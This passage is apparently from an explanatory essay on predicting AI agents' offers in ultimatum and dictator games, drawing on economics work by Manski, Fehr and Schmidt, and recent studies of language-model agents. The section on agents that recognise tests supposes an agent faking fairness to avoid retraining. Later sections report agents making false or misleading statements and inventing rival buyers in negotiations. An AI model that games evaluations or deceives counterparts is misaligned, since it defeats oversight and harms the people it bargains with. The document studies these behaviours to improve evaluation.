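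According to a correction that Yadav and colleagues issued in October 2026, the agents almost always chose strategies that matched their instructions. The resulting splits were less extreme than the instructions required. A greedy proposer should have kept at least 70 percent of the pie and a greedy responder should have held out for 60 percent. Those demands are incompatible, yet greedy pairs agreed in 93.7 percent of games. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences softens extreme behaviour. The rules could also explain this, because both players got nothing if they still disagreed after the fifth round, and even a selfish player should give way to avoid getting nothing.

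Reasoning about the other player brought the agents closer to the human norms that Yadav and colleagues had set. If expectations drive offers, prompting an agent to form them should affect its offers. But most of the differences between reasoning methods did not hold up in another analysis that accounted for related games. The measure also captures only distance from a norm, so it doesn't show whether thinking about refusals made offers larger or smaller.

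Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steered Llama 3.3 70B by altering its internal numerical values as it processed the question, rather than by giving it instructions. The model played the responder and saw offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. They recorded its internal activity at one layer when it accepted and when it refused, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier defines a direction in that activity, and adding more or less of that direction moved the model's minimum acceptable offer to chosen levels between 30 and 60 tokens.

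The direction is hard to interpret as a motive. Fan and colleagues labelled acceptances "high altruism" and refusals "low altruism", but a purely selfish responder also accepts every positive offer. Their method may have found a general tendency to say yes. With a minimum acceptable offer of 60, the language model would refuse an equal split, which an envious responder in Fehr and Schmidt's model never does.

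A second technique gives some support to the idea of copied habits. Fan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the language model's internal activity into features people can label. The most active features concerned payoffs, cooperation and competition, and the language of offers. A less active one was labeled "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". The model apparently represented the question as resembling an experiment, though this doesn't show that the resemblance affected its answer.

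A model's minimum also depends on how researchers ask for it. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 without steering began accepting offers once they exceeded 30 percent. When Araujo and Uhlig asked for the lowest share it would accept, its answers averaged 10 percent. People tend to do the opposite, refusing more offers when they have to name a minimum in advance. A proposer who relied on Llama's stated minimum would offer too little.

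### Agents with a competitor

Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4o and its two tuned versions set prices in a repeated market with two sellers. A low price is comparable to a large offer, since it leaves more of the gain from trade to the buyer, and here the rival is real:

| Agent | Prices when the instructions hinted at collusion | Prices when the instructions stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | close to monopoly | somewhat above the competitive level |
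| Selfish version | moderately above the competitive level | at the competitive level |
| Moral version | the lowest of the three, but still above the competitive level | well below the competitive level |

GPT-4o was generous to its partner in the ultimatum game but left the least to buyers in this market, perhaps because it cooperates with whichever player its instructions focus on, here the other seller. A selfish seller could also keep prices high, because in a repeated market it may expect a price cut to start a price war. The selfish version's prices also depended on the instructions, so the presence of a competitor did not by itself determine how much an agent left for the other side.

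Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues in which language-model agents overpaid in negotiations. A buyer may overpay because it is too accommodating or because it overestimates the lowest price the seller would accept.

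## Predicting an AI agent's offers when its values cannot be read

A buyer that is too accommodating and a buyer that misjudges the seller can overpay by the same amount. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, works through this problem for the ultimatum game. He imagines six types of proposer, each with one of two aims and one of three beliefs about the responder. Selfish types maximise their own expected payoff. Fair types maximise the expected product of the two players' payoffs, which is largest when the payoffs are equal. With a pie of 100, they make these offers:

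| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish type offers | Fair type offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of 0 to 100% for an offer of 100 | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish, so an offer of half doesn't show whether a proposer is selfish. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that proposers know the true acceptance rates, which leaves only their aims to infer. Manski finds this assumption implausible, because proposers have to learn the rates from limited experience, just as economists do. If it is false, the estimates of proposers' aims will be wrong.

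*Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* concludes that economic experiments don't identify the mix of types in a population but do put informative bounds on it. Suppose that, among 100 of Manski's proposers, 20 offer 25, 70 offer 50 and 10 offer 67. From the offers alone, the 20 must be selfish and the 10 must be fair. The 70 could be either, so between 10 and 80 percent of the population is fair.

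Changing the game narrows the range. If the responder cannot veto the offer, every selfish type gives nothing and every fair type gives half. This reveals the proposer's aims but not all of its beliefs, because two selfish types with different beliefs both offered 50 in the original game. Their offers differ if the proposer receives 20 when a deal fails. The one who thinks only an offer of 100 is certain to succeed now does best by offering 40, while the one who thinks 50 is certain to succeed still offers 50.

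### Behaviour without a unique explanation

Manski's proposers all choose the best offer given their aims and beliefs, but an AI agent may not. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) study what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it values, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. A planner and reward function fit the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where the policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation.

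Any reward function fits any policy π if the planner is chosen to suit it, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π. Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, since some of the simplest are absurd. An agent that always offers half might value nothing and have a planner that always produces that offer. It might value offering half for its own sake. Or it might hate offering half and have a planner that always picks what it hates most. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation hardly any longer.

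Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, so their result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the explanations people would find sensible are more complex than the absurd ones.

The result matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because it assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and can predict everything it will do. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, calls preferences "prediction-identical" if they imply the same behaviour. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. The person may like coffee, or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Both explanations predict that the person will drink coffee tomorrow, but a helper would act differently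 depending on which one they believed.

However, a forecaster sees only some of an AI agent's offers and has to extrapolate. Explanations that fit those offers equally well may predict different offers next. The post distinguishes this case from the one in the theorem. Simplicity can't help a forecaster choose between explanations whose predictions always match, but it can still help when the predictions have matched only so far. "It always offers half" is a simple rule that one different offer would refute. A planner that stores a separate answer for every situation can't be refuted, but it also gives no forecast for a situation nobody has observed.

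Mindermann and Armstrong think that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. They mention an early attempt, then under review, that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic mistakes.

Lu and colleagues propose another approach, which is to choose an agent's preferences before deploying it. They want the agent to behave consistently with a stated utility function, adapt when payoffs change and remain stable across prompts and settings. The agent still needs testing, because the preferences a developer trained for may not be the ones that govern its offers in a new game. Lu and colleagues' selfish version of GPT-4o, for example, kept making even offers in the ultimatum game.

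### Three agents that offer half

In an invented example, three agents each offer 50 out of 100. The first is selfish and thinks there is a 0.7 chance of a rival who would bid between 40 and 50, as in the earlier rival example. The second has a β of 0.6, so it dislikes being ahead so much that it would give half even as a dictator. The third gives half out of habit.

| Situation | Selfish agent | Agent with β = 0.6 | Habitual agent |
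|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival is 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of a rival is 0.3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| No rival, but the responder is known to refuse less than 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| No rival and no veto | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| No rival, no veto, and each unit given costs 2 | 0 | 0 | still gives |

Removing the rival and any veto reveals which agent is selfish, because that agent no longer has a reason to give. The other two agents still look alike, and telling them apart requires changing the price of giving.

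Suppose each unit that reaches the other player costs the giver c units. An agent that gives y keeps 100 − cy and is ahead by 100 − (1 + c)y. Its utility is

(100 − cy) − β(100 − (1 + c)y) = 100(1 − β) + [β(1 + c) − c]y.

Giving is worthwhile only if the expression in square brackets is positive, so c must be below β/(1 − β), which is 1.5 when β = 0.6. At c = 2, this agent gets a utility of 40 from giving nothing and 33.3 from an equal split of 33.3 each, so it gives nothing.

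The price at which an agent stops giving therefore measures its β. This also works for agents that give nothing in an ordinary dictator game. An agent with β = 0.25 keeps everything when the price is 1 but shares equally when the price is below 1/3.

The habitual agent's choice at a cost of 2 depends on its exact habit. If it always spends half of what it has, the other player gets 25. If it always equalises the payoffs, both get 33.3, which is also what an agent with β above two thirds would choose. At a cost of 9, an equal split would leave each player with only 10, and only an agent with β above 0.9 would still choose it. Any agent with β below 1 gives nothing once the cost is high enough, so one that gives at every cost is probably following a rule, or has a concern for the other player that Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't describe.

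### From the example to a test

Nobody seems to have applied the rivalry model to AI agents. The economics index IDEAS lists six works that cite the working-paper version by Evans and colleagues. Only one, by Zhong and colleagues, mentions artificial agents in its title, and its programs learned from their own payoffs and faced no outside rival. Citation lists can be incomplete, but for now any forecast of AI offers based on the model is an inference from work on people and simple learners.

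The example suggests changing four things one at a time: the rival, the veto, the price of giving and the agent's beliefs. An experimenter can vary the rival by telling the agent how likely a competing bid is. With bids between 40 and 50, the selfish agent switches when that chance passes 0.5, so testing 0.4 and 0.6 is more informative than testing 0.7 and 0.9.

An agent may not believe what it is told, or may bring in competitors that the instructions never mentioned. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that threatened to turn to other prospective buyers in a game that had none. This shows that a language model can introduce competitors into a two-party negotiation without being prompted to. It doesn't show that the agent's own offers depended on imagined buyers, because the agent mentioned them as a bargaining threat.

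The rival and the responder's veto need separate tests. If offers fall when the rival is removed but the responder can still refuse, the agent was offering more because it expected competition. If they fall only when the veto is removed too, it expected the responder to refuse low offers. Removing both at once, as in the three-agent example, reveals a selfish agent but not which of the two it expected.

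Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, have already varied the size of the pie and the price of dividing it in ultimatum games with people. They assumed only that each player likes a change that raises both payoffs, as long as their own rises by at least as much as the other's, and that proposers expect responders to feel the same way. Proposers' beliefs didn't have to be correct. Under these assumptions, a proposer's choices can't contradict one another. For example, a proposer who picks one split when another is available shouldn't later pick the other when the first would leave money to spare. The choices of 69 of the 83 proposers contained no such contradictions, and nine of the other 14 came very close.

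It is useful to run this check on an AI agent before trying to estimate its values. An agent that fails badly has no stable combination of aims and beliefs of the kind the assumptions allow. But passing is only weak evidence about an agent's motives. An agent that equalises payoffs out of habit would also pass, because its choices look like those of someone who cares only about the smaller payoff.

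To test an agent's beliefs, the experimenter needs both to ask it how likely each offer is to be accepted and to give it different acceptance rates to see whether its offers change with them. If the offers follow the supplied rates but not the agent's stated beliefs, its answers to the belief questions are probably unreliable.

Some evidence supports asking for beliefs directly. Bellemare and colleagues cite a study by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter in which people's choices fitted their stated beliefs better than beliefs inferred from their past decisions. They also cite work in which paying people for accurate answers made no significant difference, which matters here because it isn't clear what paying a language model would achieve. But these results concern people, and GPT-4o's even-split offers hardly changed when its stated beliefs made them far more or less attractive, so there is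 reason to trust an AI agent's answers only if they improve forecasts.

### Scoring the forecasts

A model with enough adjustable values and beliefs can reproduce any set of offers, so a forecaster has to commit to predictions for situations not used to fit it. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* provides a template. Its organisers ran one experiment to estimate models and another to test them, with separate contests for predicting the first and second players. The best of their baseline models assumed that each choice follows one of several rules, such as rational choice, maximising the joint payoff or increasing fairness, rather than a single utility function. Forecasters of AI offers should allow for a similar mixture, since one agent may behave like each of the three agents in the example at different times.

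The two experiments drew their games at random from the same distribution. For an AI agent, the same design would test whether forecasts work in more situations of a familiar kind. A harder test would be to forecast a kind of situation that the model was not fitted to. For example, the Tilburg experiment that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used contains six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six small ultimatum games, with questions about beliefs in each. One could fit a model to two of these kinds of game and forecast the third.

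When offers cluster around two values, a forecast should give the probability of each instead of an average. Suppose a forecaster who has seen only the starting game thinks each of the three agents is equally likely. With no rival and no veto, the right forecast is a one-third chance of 0 and a two-thirds chance of 50. The average is about 33, which none of the agents would offer, but a forecaster scored on squared error in the offer would do best by predicting it.

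A better rule adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast that gives 50 a probability of two thirds and 0 a probability of one third scores 0.22 if the offer is 50 and 0.89 if it is 0. A forecast that is certain of 50 scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. If the three agents are equally likely, the hedged forecast averages 0.44 and the certain one 0.67. Any model should also beat simple alternatives, such as predicting that the agent will repeat its last offer.

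### When the values don't matter

An agent's offer can sometimes be predicted to within a known margin even when its values are unknown. Suppose there is no rival and the agent knows that the responder will refuse anything below m, where m is at most 50. A selfish agent offers m, while an agent with β = 0.6 and the habitual agent both offer 50. All three offers lie between m and 50, so not knowing which kind of agent it is adds at most 50 − m to the prediction error.

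When the responder insists on 45, the forecast can miss by only 5. When the responder accepts 10, it can miss by 40. Without a veto, the selfish agent gives 0 and the others give 50. The forecast is worst when the other side has lost its power to refuse, which is also when a wrong forecast hurts that side the most. (These limits don't cover agents that misjudge the responder, as GPT-5 mini did with its very low offers.)

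This failure occurred in the Dutch experiment. Bellemare and colleagues estimated two models, one with stated beliefs and one that assumed accurate beliefs. The two fitted the responders' decisions and the older proposers' offers about equally well, but only the model with stated beliefs predicted the dictators' gifts well. A forecaster who had checked only the responders and the older proposers would have had little reason to prefer that model.

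An agent can therefore offer good terms for a long time to customers who can refuse, without giving any evidence about how it would treat customers who can't. Its terms could get worse without anyone retraining or reprogramming it, because the last competing seller may close or customers may come to depend on a service that only this agent controls. The most useful test to run in advance is one in which the other side can't refuse, even if no such situation is planned.

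### Agents that recognise a test

That test works only if the agent behaves the same way in real bargaining. An agent that recognises an experiment may expect the people running it to retrain or withdraw it if it looks greedy. The evaluator then has a kind of veto, even in a dictator game. A selfish agent gives half if looking greedy would be worse for it than losing 50 points, and points in an experiment may be worth nothing to it. In the price test, it could also imitate a fair-minded agent by giving at a price of 1 and stopping at 2, if it knew that such an agent would do so.

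Language models have been trained on the literature on these games, though the studies described earlier don't show that a model changed its offers because it recognised a test. An evaluator could place the same decision in ordinary work, without the words "proposer" and "responder", and check whether the offers change. If they change a lot, offers made in the test may not predict offers made in ordinary work. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

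Offers can also change between settings for reasons unrelated to testing. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including a version of the ultimatum game in which two agents took turns proposing splits of $100. In some runs, one agent could consult a simulated user during the negotiation, while in others it received a written description of the user's preferences at the start. The payoffs and preferences were the same in both cases.

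In the ultimatum game, the side with a user earned about 26 percent more, and all eight models showed a significant gain. The average gain over all seven games was 13.7 percent. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages, so what the user said seems to have mattered more than the user's presence. A forecast based on agents working alone would have overestimated the offers that agents with a user made to the other side.

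The presence of a user also roughly doubled false or misleading statements and other misconduct towards the other side. The misconduct persisted even with neutral messages and was unrelated to how much the agents earned. Neither a forecast of offers nor a score based only on the final splits would reveal it.

### Beliefs that change during bargaining

An agent's offers can jump without any change in its values, because it learns about the other side as it bargains. In the rival example, a selfish agent that puts the chance of a rival at 0.3 opens with an offer of 0. That offer fails only if there is a rival, so after one failure the agent is certain that a rival exists and offers 50. Someone who had estimated its values from the opening offer would be surprised by the next one, so the forecast has to include how the agent learns. Manski also argues that predicting people's behaviour in a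 new setting may require knowing how they would form expectations there.

Labelling opponents as AI can be enough to lower a player's first offer. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports on negotiations in which each player faced two opponents labelled human or AI. Players labelled human made first offers averaging 3.02 points when both opponents were labelled human and 2.50 when both were labelled AI. For players labelled AI, the averages were 3.09 and 2.63. Among players labelled human, the difference grew from round to round.

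But the money players kept in the final agreements did not differ significantly with the partner's label. An accurate forecast of opening offers may therefore predict the agreement poorly. It is safer to score predictions of the whole sequence of offers separately from predictions of the agreement.

### Counterparts who know the forecast

A reliable forecast is also useful to the people bargaining with the agent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests that people who realise they are negotiating with language models that readily concede may rationally bargain harder. This is a conjecture about the future; people in the experiment consistently proposed fair trades, perhaps because they thought they were dealing with other people. If the conjecture is right, publishing a forecast would change the responses that the forecast depends on.

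The selfish agent is the easiest of the three to exploit. If a seller falsely mentions another bidder and the agent's estimate of the chance of a rival bidder rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent raises its offer from 0 to 50. If a responder convinces the agent that they will refuse anything below 80, the agent offers 80, because it prefers keeping 20 to getting nothing.

The agent with β = 0.6 doesn't react to the invented bidder, since it was already offering half. It also refuses extreme demands. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy, α, is at least as large as β, so this agent has an α of at least 0.6. If it offers y, with y above 50, it keeps 100 − y and loses at least 0.6(2y − 100) to envy. Its utility is negative once y passes about 73, so it would rather have no deal than give 80. A forecaster who has seen only offers of 50 can't predict which demands an agent will refuse, and should test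 demands above half as well as low minimums.

### Goals that aren't about shares

All these tests assume that the agent cares about how the pie is divided. It may instead want to close as many deals as possible, finish quickly or please its user. Such an agent's offers can look self-interested. In the Dutch experiment, an offer of 45 percent was both the most likely to be accepted and the most profitable, so an agent that cared only about closing the deal and a selfish proposer who knew the true acceptance rates would both choose it.

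If the responder has no veto, the selfish proposer gives nothing, but the agent that wants only a deal has no preference among splits, because every split goes through. It may give half one day and nothing the next, depending on the wording of its instructions. A β estimated from such choices would not measure a taste for fairness.

An agent may also accept a poor share in exchange for something outside the game. Pan and colleagues describe one that offered to lower its hourly rate to $100 in return for guaranteed future work, although future work wasn't among the terms it could negotiate. The offer would look generous to an evaluator who recorded only the rate. To predict such an agent's offers, an evaluator has to know what else it is trying to get. Varying the rival, the veto and the price of giving won't reveal that unless the experiment also lets the agent trade for it.
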